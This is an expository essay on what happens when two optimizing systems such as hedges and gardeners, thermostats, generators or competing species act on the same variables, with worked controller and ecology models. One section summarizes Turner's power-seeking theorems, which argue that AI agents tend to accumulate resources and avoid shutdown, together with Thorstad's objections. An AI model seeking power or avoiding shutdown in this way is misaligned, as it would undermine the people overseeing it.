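# What happens to each system's goals when two optimizing systems collide

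## Optimizing systems, their goals and what counts as a collision

Many things push some part of the world towards a particular condition and push back when something moves it away. Thermostats do this with the temperature of a room, trees with their own growth, firms with market share and chess programs with the position on a board. Control engineers, ecologists, game theorists and computer scientists have each worked out parts of what happens when two such systems act on the same thing, mostly in their own vocabulary, but no single discipline studies the whole subject. The common question is whether one system achieves its goal, the two share, or they end up in a state that neither was aiming for.

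Suppose a gardener wants to keep a hedge at 1.5 metres, but the hedge would grow to five if left alone. Every June the gardener cuts it back to 1.5 metres, and by the following June it has grown to 1.9. There are two good answers to what has happened to the hedge's goal: the hedge is as disposed as ever to grow to five metres, and it will never reach that height.

### A definition that needs no mind

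Talking about a hedge's goal requires a definition that does not assume a mind. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives one that AI safety researchers have debated ever since. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of configurations, its target set, from any point in a larger set, its basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way. The system includes both the thing that acts and the thing it acts on.

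For a thermostat set to 20 degrees, the target set is every state of the house in which the room is within a fraction of a degree of 20. The basin includes a room at 12 or 19 degrees. It also includes a room where someone has just opened a window, because the heater runs longer and the temperature climbs back. The basin ends where the heater cannot keep the room from cooling even at full power, which may happen if the window stays open through a January night. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the example of a room without a working heating system, which drifts towards the outdoor temperature, to show why control takes more than having a goal.

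A growing tree has a looser target, since any of the countless shapes of a full-grown tree counts. The basin includes every state with a living tree or a viable seed in the ground. Sawing off a branch changes the final shape, but the tree still grows to full size, and many trees will regrow from a stump. No part of the tree directs this process, which is one reason Flint wrote about optimizing systems and was wary of the word "optimizer".

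For a chess program, the target set contains the positions in which it has checkmated its opponent. Daniel C also used a chess player, in a 2025 essay on the physics of optimization, to illustrate how many possible midgame positions lead to a narrow range of results. The disturbances are the opponent's moves, so the width of the basin depends on the opponent as well as the program, and inspecting the program alone won't reveal it. The program wins against a beginner from almost any position, even a rook down, but may win against an equal opponent from very few.

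Flint also proposed grading such systems by how many kinds of disturbance they can absorb and how large those disturbances can be, how cleanly they divide into a part that acts and a part that is acted on, and how small a change would give them a different target. A thermostat can be retargeted by turning its dial, while retargeting a tree, for example to grow leaves of another shape, would require rewriting the genes in all its cells at once.

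Readers soon found awkward cases. If a metal bar is heated at one end and then left alone, its temperature evens out, from nearly any starting distribution and despite further heating on the way. By the definition, the bar optimizes for an even temperature. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) requires a goal state to lie far from equilibrium, so that the system has to keep using energy to reach it and stay there. That rules out the bar, and also a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, which Flint had accepted as a weak case. *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, instead accepts simple attractors as optimizers, though uninteresting ones. (An attractor is a state, or a repeating set of states, that a system settles into and returns to after small disturbances.) The energy condition seems more useful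 for studying collisions, since a system that must keep using energy has something to lose to a rival.

A more serious worry is that the verdict depends on the state space, the list of variables that the observer chooses to track. If the observer adds a thousand variables that the system's dynamics reset to zero at every step, the set of starting states grows enormously while the target set stays the same size. A weak optimizer now looks like a powerful one, though nothing physical has changed. Coarse descriptions don't always work either. Butterfield (2011), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, examined when a description that groups fine-grained states together has dynamics of its own. It does when states in the same group always move to the same next group. Otherwise, the coarse variables follow no law of their own, and one cannot straightforwardly say what states they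 tend toward.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, only how well some formal model fits the system. That may well be right, but claims about a system's goals can still be tested, because a model that fits makes predictions about what the system will do after a disturbance, and those predictions can be wrong.

A driver who wants to go as fast as possible has no target states, because a higher speed would always be better. A critic whose review appears with Flint's essay argued more generally that agents usually rank outcomes by degrees, while the definition only separates states inside the target set from states outside it. The same critic thought the clause about disturbances was redundant, since a system that stays in its basin after a disturbance must by definition still head for the target. The critic also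 thought the definition missed learning, which lets an agent steer in many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without learning, the critic argued, the definition puts the risks of AI in the same class as pandemics, because bacteria also optimize for infection.

The definition is therefore too broad to mark off dangerous AI, but its breadth is useful for comparing collisions, since these also occur between bacteria. It lets us describe hedges, heaters and chess programs in the same terms, and we can test a system by pushing it off course and seeing whether it comes back. However, the observer has to name the variables before the test and stick to them.

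### What the word "goal" can mean

In the fullest sense, a goal is something that a system represents. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats it as a mental state that orients behaviour towards what is likely to achieve the goal and away from what is not. In the paper's example, someone whose goal is to run the Boston marathon can plan for a race that is months away, and can also amend the goal. If they add "without getting injured", they keep doing practice runs but increase the length more gradually.

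A set point is much simpler, just a reference value and a mechanism that opposes departures from it. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* (2018) still treats the value as information that the system embodies, whether it is a number in a digital thermostat or a feature of how someone built an analogue one. But the device doesn't need to anticipate anything. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the same point about living things, which can compensate for disturbances and return to a state that keeps them alive without anticipation.

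Populations under selection have goals in a still weaker sense. A population of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic moves towards resistance, although no bacterium represents resistance and no mechanism measures how far off it is. The population changes only because resistant cells leave more descendants. Busseniers and colleagues call survival and reproduction the implicit goal of evolved systems, on the ground that selection has eliminated the systems that did not achieve it. *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (2015) denies that high fitness by itself is a real goal, because evolution has no foresight. Fitness is also not a particular condition of the world, since, as Butterfield remarks, what makes a cockroach fit is very different from what makes a daffodil fit. For such populations "target set" is the safer term, because it describes the states they tend towards and leaves open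 whether anything is trying to reach them.

Biologists make a similar distinction between having a goal and acting as if one had it. In *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, Bourrat and Barron (2026) suggest a rough test for which biological entities are candidates for having goals. An entity passes if it can keep itself going when moved elsewhere in its normal environment. Most organisms pass, as do many cells and insect colonies. A gene or a heart fails because it works only in one particular place within something larger. Bourrat and Barron admit the test is crude, but it helps in deciding which two things are colliding, such as two animals rather than their hearts. They also note that goals are relative to a time horizon. A cheetah's goal is to catch prey, and it is equally to leave offspring, so two cheetahs may compete for a gazelle one afternoon and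 mate later that week.

In each of these senses, we need to distinguish a system's held goal, which is what it is still disposed to pursue, from the realised outcome, which is where the world ends up. Measuring the hedge gives the realised outcome, but finding its held goal takes an experiment, such as sending the gardener away for a few years and seeing whether the hedge grows taller. An outcome can also match a goal that is no longer held. Suppose the gardener loses interest and a run of dry summers stunts the hedge at 1.5 metres. The hedge is at the height the gardener once wanted, but nobody is keeping it there. It would look like a freshly cut hedge until the next wet spring, when it would grow and nobody would trim it back.

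The experiment works less well on systems that plan. A prisoner whose guard leaves for five minutes may sit still because he expects the guard to return, and an observer would be wrong to conclude that he no longer wants to escape.

### When two systems collide

A collision begins when two optimizing systems come to affect the same variables or resources and no state they could jointly bring about lies in both target sets. Sometimes the targets contradict each other, as when the hedge cannot be both 1.5 and five metres tall, or when two controllers with different settings share one room. Often a shared resource is too limited to meet both targets. Two farms that need 40 and 50 litres of water a second can both draw on a stream that carries 100. If the stream falls to 70 in a dry summer, they collide, although neither farm has changed its goal.

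The descriptions of two goals are not enough to tell whether they will collide. Two people who each want the last cup of coffee describe their goal the same way, but they are in conflict. A beekeeper and an apple grower have different goals and benefit each other.

There is nonetheless a general argument that systems with unrelated goals will tend to get in each other's way. It comes from Alexander Turner, who has tried to make precise the old idea that power is useful for almost anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out the mathematics before attacking the conclusion. An agent moves among a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Write V\*(s) for the most that it could collect starting from state s, and R(s) for the reward of s itself. The power of the state is then an average,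 E, over many reward functions that the agent might have:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in the current state, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power defined this way measures how well placed an agent is, on average, across the goals it might have.

Turner and colleagues proved that, for most goals, having more options means having more power. Suppose the futures available from one state include a copy of every future available from another, once some states are relabelled. Then, of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many favour the first state as favour the second. In their illustration, an agent can enter a right-hand room with two spots, where it can stay at either or move between them; a similar left-hand room, where it cannot stay at one of the spots; or permanent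 shutdown. Most shufflings favour the right-hand room over the left, and either room over shutdown. They conjectured from this that agents which care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. If energy, money and control over future events are useful for nearly every goal, two systems with nothing else in common may both seek them and so collide.

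Optimizing systems can also collide for a physical reason. Daniel C points out that an agent can reduce disorder only in part of the world. It has to release waste heat somewhere, store a record of the disorder in its own memory, or use information it already has about the thing it is putting in order. The heat one system releases can end up in the part of the world that another is trying to order. If two neighbours' air conditioners face the same narrow courtyard, each heats the air that the other has to cool, even though they serve separate rooms and have separate settings.

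Thorstad objects to several steps in the argument about power. Even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone without limit. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The theorem is also fragile because, as in the state-space objection to Flint, describing the world differently changes the answer. If a large closed network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state, the agent can wander about in it counting sheep but can never leave. This network offers more options than either room, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour entering it. One might reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but if so, counting states was never a good guide to how it would treat shutdown. *Will artificial agents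 pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim about power but perhaps little predictive use, since one cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they give.

Thorstad disputes the claim that AI systems will disempower humanity, but collisions require much less than that. Two farmers can collide over a stream even if neither wants to own the valley. Turner's argument gives a reason to look for contact over resources even where goals seem unrelated. Whether contact becomes collision depends on measurable quantities, chiefly how much each system needs and how much there is. A system with a target it can reach will eventually stop drawing on the supply, and there may be enough left over. A system with an unlimited goal, like the driver who wants to go ever faster, never stops, so it will sooner or later collide with anything that uses the same supply.

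### Where the pair settles

Since a basin of attraction can depend on the opponent, it makes sense to treat the two systems and their surroundings as one dynamical system, with a single state and a rule that takes each state to the next. This joint system often has several attractors. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) describes an attractor as a mode of functioning and scores the resilience of each one separately. Separate scores are useful here because either rival may prevail, depending on the starting state, and one outcome may be much easier to disrupt than the other.

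The possible endings have names, which the two farms can illustrate.

| Outcome | Where the pair settles | The farms in a dry summer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domination | In or close to one system's target set, at the other's expense | The upstream farm takes all it needs and the lower fields wither |
| Coexistence | Both systems persist and each partly reaches its target | Each farm waters about three quarters of its land |
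| Merger | The two come to act as one system with a single goal that answers to both | The owners form one company and plan for the whole valley |
| Mutual disruption | Each system's efforts keep the other from its target, and both do worse than they would alone | Each owner wrecks the other's sluice |
| Emergent target | In a stable outcome that lies in neither target set | Each owner builds a dam against the other's, and the two dams hold a lake in place |

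To apply the table, one needs to know how close each system gets to its target with the other present, and how close it would have got alone. The cut-offs between labels are a matter of judgement. The gardener dominates when the hedge swings between 1.5 and 1.9 metres, but with a cut only every eight years the hedge would reach more than four metres, and coexistence would be the better label. The labels can also overlap. A compromise that neither system was aiming for can be both coexistence, which describes how well each system does, and an emergent target, which describes where the pair settles.

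Merger is the only entry in the table that nobody can establish from the realised outcome, because it is a claim about the goals the systems hold. Two farms under a strict treaty might water exactly the same fields as a single company would. A merged goal is also different from a blend of two behaviours. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes a rat that wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. A rat with the combined goal should plan the best route to all three cheeses, which is generally different from a combination of the two routes it would have taken for the separate goals.

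A truce is hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose two armies stop along a line that then doesn't move for years. Territorially, this is coexistence, and if neither side chose the line but both restore it after every skirmish, it is also an emergent target. It may be a merger as well, depending on what would happen if one army withdrew. If the other would advance, both held goals are intact and only the balance of force keeps the line in place. But if each side has begun to defend the line for its own sake, against its own hawks and against outsiders, a shared goal has started to form. The answer also depends on the time horizon, since a truce that is stable over a decade may be a pause in a century-long war.

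The other hard case is a loser that keeps its goal but loses all influence, such as a government in exile that nobody obeys. The realised outcome is clearly domination, yet the exiles want exactly what they wanted before. By Flint's definition they are no longer an optimizing system with respect to their country, because there is no starting state from which they now move it towards their target. They still have a goal in the represented sense. A thermostat with a cut wire is in the same position, with its dial still at 20 while the room cools. Selection produces a similar case when a weed cleared from a field survives as dormant seed in the soil. These losers' goals should not be recorded as destroyed. If the exiles gained an army, someone mended the wire or a plough brought up the seed, the contest would start again where it left off, which would not happen if the winner had changed what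 the loser was disposed to do.

### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory simplifies all this by leaving out how the systems work and keeping their choices. Each player picks an action, and each combination of actions gives every player a payoff, a number for how good the result is by that player's standards. Payoffs don't require a target set, so game theory can also describe the driver who wants to go ever faster.

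In a zero-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to zero. Chess is an example if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. In a constant-sum game, the payoffs add up to some other fixed total. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree. The two farms are in a mixed-motive game because they disagree about how to divide the water, but both would prefer any reasonable division to two wrecked sluices.

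A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. In 2021, in work that Turner supervised, Stavrianos used this idea to study when power becomes scarce. A player's power here is the most it could expect to get, given what the others are doing. In a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' powers add up to at least that total, and equal it only at a Nash equilibrium. For example, in one children's game, two players each show a coin, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, the matcher can get 1 by continuing and the other player could get 1 by switching to tails, so their powers add up to 2 even though the payoffs add up to 0. The surplus comes from a mistake that nobody has yet exploited. If both choose at random with even odds, neither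 can expect more than 0, and the surplus disappears. This fits Turner's picture of agents that don't fight over resources until they become sufficiently advanced. However, Stavrianos proved the result only for constant-sum games, where the players' interests are opposed from the start, and most collisions are not constant-sum.

The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects. In the usual version the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with A's payoff first in each cell:

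| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and by symmetry it is better for B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both to defect and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated. If they took turns exploiting each other, each would alternate between 5 and 0 and average 2.5 a round, which is still less than 3.

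Whether payoffs of 1 and 1 count as mutual disruption depends on what each player would have had alone, which the table omits. A Nash equilibrium also need not be an attractor. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice, but whether the players ever reach it, or return to it after a slip, depends on the rule by which they revise their choices. Because the payoffs stay fixed, a player stuck at 1 still prefers 5 to 3. A game in this form can therefore show how a realised outcome goes wrong, but it cannot represent a change in a player's held goal.

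## Two controllers acting on one variable

The simplest collision is between two feedback controllers, such as thermostats, with different set points. Suppose an office has two heat pumps that can each heat or cool. One person sets the first to 18 degrees, and another sets the second to 24. It is 0 degrees outside, and the office would also be at 0 with both machines off.

Count output in units that each warm the room by one degree, with negative numbers for cooling, and assume that the room responds at once. The temperature x is then the sum of the two outputs:

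x = u₁ + u₂

Each pump's output is proportional to its error, the gap between its set point r and the temperature:

u₁ = k₁(r₁ − x) and u₂ = k₂(r₂ − x)

The gain k is the output a pump produces per degree of error. Let the 18-degree pump have a gain of 20 and the 24-degree pump a gain of 10.

### The compromise and its cost

Putting the numbers in gives x = 20(18 − x) + 10(24 − x) = 600 − 30x, so x = 600/31, or about 19.4 degrees. This is slightly below 20, the average of the two set points weighted by gain, because a proportional controller has no output when it has no error, so it always stops before its set point. Alone, the 18-degree pump would hold the room at 17.1 degrees and the 24-degree pump would hold it at 21.8.

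At 19.4 degrees, the room is above one pump's set point and below the other's, so the 18-degree pump cools with an output of about −27 while the 24-degree pump heats with about +46. To hold the room alone, the first would need only about 17 units and the second about 22. Both also miss their set points by more than they would alone: the 18-degree pump by 1.4 degrees instead of 0.9, and the 24-degree pump by 4.6 instead of 2.2. This is mutual disruption, though a mild case for the first pump. The 19.4-degree temperature is also an emergent target, much simpler than those that arise in games, because the room returns to it after a disturbance even though neither pump is set to 19.4.

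### One apparent controller

A visitor who cannot see the pumps tries to change the temperature with a portable heater. If the heater adds d units, the temperature becomes (600 + d)/31, so warming the room by one degree takes 31 units. A single pump with a gain of 30 and a set point of 20 would give the same formula.

McClelland demonstrated this effect in 1993 at a meeting of the Control Systems Group, whose members apply control theory to living things. Taylor's *Powers of Perceptual Control* reports that an outsider who pushed on the contested variable found what looked like one controller, which Taylor calls a "Giant Virtual Controller". Its gain was the sum of the two real gains, and its set point was the average of the two real set points, weighted by their gains. Each real controller senses only that the variable barely moves however hard it pushes, not that there is a conflict.

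Two opposing pumps can look very much like a single pump that has reached its set point and stopped. If the visitor adds 20 units of heat, the room reaches 20 degrees and the pumps' combined output falls to zero, but one is cooling with 40 units and the other is heating with 40.

William Powers, who founded the approach to behaviour that McClelland and Taylor use, described a test of this kind in Closed Loop's *Conflict, Belief, Standards* (1992). An experimenter and a subject hold opposite ends of two rubber bands knotted together. If the subject mirrors the experimenter's every movement, keeping the knot almost still, the subject is controlling the knot's position, and the place where it stays is the reference level. By the same reasoning, the office temperature is controlled with a reference level of 20, although nobody chose 20. *Social Control* (2021) therefore warns researchers to distinguish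 such "virtual controlled variables" from variables that a group really controls. Researchers can make that distinction in the office by switching off one pump, which moves the temperature to 17.1 or 21.8, but not by pushing on the temperature.

### Escalation and the reserve of force

Many controllers do not tolerate a lasting error. An integral controller adds up its error over time, and its output keeps changing until the error is zero. With time in hours, the pumps become:

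du₁/dt = 20(18 − x) and du₂/dt = 10(24 − x)

Adding the two gives dx/dt = 600 − 30x, so the temperature settles at 20 within minutes, but the pumps' outputs keep changing. The 18-degree pump has an error of −2, so its output falls by 40 units an hour. The 24-degree pump has an error of +4, so its output rises by 40 units an hour. These changes cancel, so the temperature stays at 20. If both pumps started from zero, their outputs after ten hours would be about −387 and +407.

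No real machine could keep this up. Suppose the 18-degree pump can produce at most 100 units in either direction and the 24-degree pump 300. These numbers are unrealistic for an office, but they keep the arithmetic simple. After a little under three hours, the 18-degree pump reaches its limit of −100. The other pump's output rises from 120 to 124, and the room warms to 24 degrees. Taylor writes that once one side reaches its limit, the other controls the variable as though the weaker one were not there. That is true of the temperature, but the 24-degree pump now needs 124 units to hold the room at 24 degrees, when it would need only 24 if it ran alone.

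If the limits are swapped, the 24-degree pump saturates first and the room goes to 18, although neither gain has changed. With limits L₁ and L₂ for the two pumps, and machines strong enough to heat the room at all, there is a general rule:

- if L₂ − L₁ is below 18, the room ends at 18;
- if L₂ − L₁ is above 24, the room ends at 24;
- in between, the room ends at L₂ − L₁ itself.

The gains do not appear in this rule. They determine the room's temperature during the conflict and how fast the outputs grow, but the winner depends on how much power each pump has available. The 24-degree pump needs a margin because some of its heat warms the room instead of opposing the other pump. In the middle range both pumps run at full power and neither controls the temperature, so a visitor's heater would have its full effect on the room. The starting temperature doesn't matter either, since the joint system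 has only one attractor and every starting state leads to it.

Forecasting the result therefore requires knowing the output limits and whether the controllers accumulate their errors. The proportional pumps never came near their limits, so their gains determined the result. A temperature record would be a poor guide, because it would show a steady 20 for nearly three hours and then a sudden climb.

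The 18-degree pump has lost the contest, but its set point is still 18. It may also keep adding up error that it can no longer correct, which engineers call integral windup. *Anti-windup strategies for biomolecular control systems facilitated by model reduction theory* describes the same problem in controllers built from molecules. In the office, the pump's calculated output falls by another 120 units every hour while its real output stays at −100. If someone switches off the 24-degree pump after ten hours, the 18-degree pump has to work off nearly 1,200 units of stored error before its cooling eases. It runs at full power for another half hour, and in the model the room drops to −100 degrees before it settles at 18.

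### Better controllers and worse conflicts

Powers thought conflict was the most serious malfunction a brain could have short of physical damage. He wrote in his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception* that "the higher the quality of the control system, the more violent and disabling" the conflict (reproduced in *Powers on Conflict in Control Systems*, 2013). His example was two people pushing on opposite sides of a swinging door. Each person pushes harder when the door moves the wrong way, whereas two rocks that rolled against each other would stop.

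Changing the gains of the proportional pumps tests the claim about violence.

| Gains of the 18- and 24-degree pumps | Room with each pump alone | Room with both | Outputs with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 1 | 12.0 and 12.0 | 15.0 | +6 and +9 |
| 20 and 10 | 17.1 and 21.8 | 19.4 | −27 and +46 |
| 200 and 100 | 17.9 and 23.8 | 19.9 | −387 and +407 |

Powers was right that higher gains make the conflict more violent. Raising both gains tenfold moves the shared temperature by about half a degree, but multiplies the heating by nearly nine and the cooling by fourteen. When both gains are very low, the pumps don't conflict. Both heat the room, and each brings it closer to the other's set point. They start to oppose each other only when the 24-degree pump's gain passes 3, above which it could warm the room past 18 degrees by itself.

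"Disabling" is harder to measure. One measure is how far the room's temperature moves when a pump's dial is turned up by one degree. Either pump in the middle row moves it by more than 0.9 degrees when running alone. When both run, the 18-degree pump moves it by 0.65 and the 24-degree pump by 0.32. The figures in the bottom row are almost the same, 0.66 and 0.33, because a pump's influence depends mainly on its share of the total gain. Better proportional controllers thus waste far more effort without disabling each other much more. Powers wrote that conflict puts parts of the brain out of action as if someone had cut them out, yet leaves their unwanted influence in place. Integral controllers fit this description better. Once the 18-degree pump has saturated, turning its dial to 19 does nothing, but the 24-degree pump must still offset its 100 units of cooling.

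The same problem arises in power grids. Each generator has a governor that controls its speed, and therefore the frequency of its current. A generator running alone can use a governor that adds up the frequency error over time and keeps correcting until the error is zero. Connected generators cannot all do this because their set points are never exactly equal, so one pushes the system's speed up while another pushes it down (Overbye, 2021, *ECEN 667 Power System Stability, Lecture 12*). This causes an oscillation called hunting, which does not occur in the office model because its room responds without delay.

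Small measurement errors are enough to keep controllers that share a variable from settling. Dörfler and Grammatico (2016), in *Gather-and-broadcast frequency control in power systems*, proved that a grid whose integral controllers have constant measurement errors can settle at a common frequency only if it has one such controller or all the errors are identical. This is because an integral controller stops adjusting only when its measured frequency equals the target, and no single frequency can match the target on meters with different errors. When Dörfler and Grammatico gave the controllers random errors in a simulation of the New England grid, the frequency became unstable.

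One remedy is to make the controllers less accurate on purpose. Under droop control, a generator's target frequency falls as its output rises. In Overbye's example, a generator supplying 85 megawatts drops out, leaving two others rated at 500 and 250 megavolt-amperes. They take up the load in proportion to their ratings, about 57 and 28 megawatts, and the frequency settles at 59.66 hertz. A slower control system that covers the whole area then brings it back to 60.

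*Robust Decentralized Secondary Frequency Control in Power Systems* (Weitenberg, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) studies a "leaky" integral controller, which gradually discards the error it has accumulated. A smaller leak brings the frequency closer to its target but makes the controller more sensitive to measurement errors. The office pumps show the same trade-off. If each accumulating pump also loses output at a rate of u per hour, the pumps settle exactly where the proportional pumps did, at outputs of −27 and +46. With a tenth of that leak, they settle at the values in the bottom row of the table.

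The remedy suits a grid because the set points differ only by accident, and any compromise between them is close to what every operator wants. In the office, a leak would limit the waste but still leave the room at a temperature nobody chose.

### Removing the conflict

Sometimes the conflict disappears if each controller pushes in only one direction. If the 18-degree pump could only heat and the 24-degree pump could only cool, the first would keep the room from falling below 18 degrees and the second would keep it from rising above 24. *Frequency switching between oscillatory homeostats and the regulation of p53* describes similar pairs in the body, where blood calcium stays between about 9 and 10 milligrams per decilitre. One controller maintains the lower limit by adjusting inflow, and the other maintains the upper limit by adjusting outflow. If the inflow controller's set point is above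 the outflow controller's, the two can work against each other and wind up, meaning that their control signals keep growing.

Adding a second independent variable can also resolve the conflict. Suppose the two people sit at separate desks, and each pump responds to the temperature at its owner's desk. With numbers from Taylor's example of two people who see the same object from slightly different angles, the first desk's temperature is u₁ + u₂ and the second's is 0.8u₁ + 1.2u₂. Outputs of u₁ = −6 and u₂ = +24 then give exactly 18 degrees at the first desk and 24 at the second. Both owners get the temperature they want, and the pumps do less work than they did in the shared room.

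The more alike the two measurements are, the larger the outputs this solution requires. If the second desk's temperature were 0.98u₁ + 1.02u₂, the outputs would have to be −141 and +159. The 18-degree pump can only reach −100, so its desk would end up at 19.6 degrees while the other reached 24. The conflict would partly return, even though a pair of outputs that satisfies both set points still exists.

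Stability also depends on which thermostat controls each pump. If an installer connected each accumulating pump to the other desk's thermostat, the outputs that satisfied both desks would still exist, but any small departure from them would grow. Miller and Cannon (2018), in *Combined mechanisms of neural firing rate homeostasis*, found the same kind of failure in a model of a neuron with two slow controllers. One adjusts the neuron's threshold, the input it needs before it becomes active, and the other adjusts the strength of its incoming connections. If both controllers respond to the average firing rate but have different set points, they keep adjusting until they reach a biological limit.

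The firing rate changes much faster than the controllers do, so one controller can regulate its average and the other the average of its square. In a simulation, both controllers met their targets of 10 hertz for the average and 15 hertz for the square root of the average square. These targets are compatible because they imply a positive variance, 15² − 10² = 125. With the targets exchanged, the variance would have to be −125, which is impossible, and the controllers wound up. Even with compatible targets, the system was unstable when the threshold controller regulated the average square and the connection controller regulated the average, because connection strength mainly affects how much the rate varies.

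Controllers with separate variables can still compete for a resource. Agner and Rantzer (2024), in *On PI-control in Capacity-Limited Networks*, studied a model that fits district heating, where each building has its own thermostat but all draw hot water from one plant. On a very cold day, the plant cannot bring every building to its set point. The thermostats in the model combine proportional and integral control, with a correction that prevents windup. Under fairly general conditions, they settle without communicating at a single stable state that minimizes a weighted sum of their errors. That state can still leave one building very cold. In a second version, a shared signal makes every controller reduce its demand when any of them reaches a limit. If that system has an equilibrium, it minimizes the largest error. In both versions, a thermostat with its valve fully open still receives some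 heat for its own building, so saturation leads to coexistence rather than the domination seen in the shared office.

### Foresight and changing goals

The office model omits much of what people do in a conflict. Its pumps cannot look ahead, so the 18-degree pump spends nearly three hours building up to full power even though its lower limit has already determined the outcome. They also have no model of each other. An owner who understood the other proportional pump could turn the 18-degree dial down to 15.9 and get exactly 18 degrees. If the other owner replied by turning the 24-degree dial up to 42.6, the room would go to 24. If both owners kept doing this, they would reproduce the escalation of the integral controllers by hand.

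The set points are also constants, so the model can show a controller losing but not changing its goal. Powers described such a change in Closed Loop. A popular coach at his high school told pupils that they could do better, and they strained to avoid his disapproval. Eventually many gave up on pleasing him and put up with the disapproval, while still trying to look as if they were making an effort.

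## Which competitor survives when populations or communities meet

When two populations compete for food or space, one of them can disappear, whereas both heat pumps were still in the office after their conflict, whichever one prevailed. Ecologists have spent about a century working out when this happens. Their main test is to let one species settle at the numbers its surroundings can support, add a few individuals of another species, and see whether the newcomers multiply or die out.

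*A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence* (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025) defines a species' invasion growth rate as its average growth per individual when it is rare and the rest of the community is at its steady state. Ecologists speak of mutual invasibility when each of two species has a positive invasion growth rate against the other. Whichever becomes rare should then recover, so neither should eliminate the other. A few newcomers barely affect the residents, so an experimenter only needs to know how well the newcomers grow in the conditions the residents have created.

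### The competition equations

In the 1920s, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra independently wrote down equations for competing species. For two species they are:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₁N₁ − α₂₂N₂)

N is a species' density and r is its growth rate without crowding. The coefficient α₁₂ measures how much each unit of species 2 slows the growth of species 1, and α₁₁ and α₂₂ measure how much each species slows its own growth. If α₁₁ and α₂₂ are both 1, either species living alone settles at a density of 1 from any starting density above zero.

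Suppose a few individuals of species 1 arrive after species 2 has settled at 1. Since N₁ is almost zero, species 1 grows at a rate of r₁(1 − α₁₂) per individual. It can therefore invade if α₁₂ is below 1, meaning that the residents hold the newcomers back less than they hold back each other. Likewise, species 2 can invade species 1 if α₂₁ is below 1.

Suppose α₁₂ is 0.4 and α₂₁ is 0.9. Both species can invade, and they settle at densities of about 0.94 and 0.16. Ecologists call this coexistence because both persist. But species 1 has lost almost nothing, while species 2 has less than a sixth of the density it would reach alone, so this is close to domination by the definitions used for the two farms.

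If α₂₁ is 1.2 instead, species 2 can no longer invade. Species 1 still can, so it excludes species 2 whenever both are present at the start. The growth rates r₁ and r₂ affect how long this takes but not which species wins, much as the gains of the accumulating pumps did not determine which pump won.

With α₁₂ at 1.2 and α₂₁ at 1.5, neither species can invade the other, so whichever fills the site first keeps it. Ecologists call this a priority effect. This joint system has two attractors, unlike the office, which had only one, so predicting the winner requires knowing the starting numbers. If the species have equal growth rates, species 1 wins whenever it starts with more than two fifths as many individuals as species 2. Species 1 has the larger basin of attraction because it harms species 2 more than species 2 harms it.

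Modern coexistence theory, which grew out of work by the ecologist Peter Chesson, describes the same outcomes with two other quantities. *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence* gives them for two species. Niche overlap, ρ, compares how strongly the species limit each other with how strongly they limit themselves. The fitness ratio, κ₁/κ₂, shows which species suffers less from competition overall.

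ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

κ₁/κ₂ = √(α₂₁α₂₂ / α₁₂α₁₁)

The two species coexist if ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

| α₁₂ and α₂₁ | ρ | κ₁/κ₂ | 1/ρ | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.67 | The ratio is within the range, so both species persist |
| 0.4 and 1.2 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 1.44 | The ratio is above the range, so species 1 excludes species 2 |
| 1.2 and 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.75 | ρ is above 1/ρ, so there is no range, and the first to arrive wins |

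The rule is equivalent to the two invasion tests. Multiplying κ₁/κ₂ by ρ gives α₂₁/α₁₁, which is below 1 exactly when species 2 can invade, and dividing it by ρ gives α₂₂/α₁₂, which is above 1 exactly when species 1 can. Unlike the tests, the rule separates how alike the species are from how unequal they are. At a niche overlap of 0.95, they can coexist only if the fitness ratio is within about 5% of 1. At an overlap of 0.2, one species can be nearly five times as fit as the other without excluding it.

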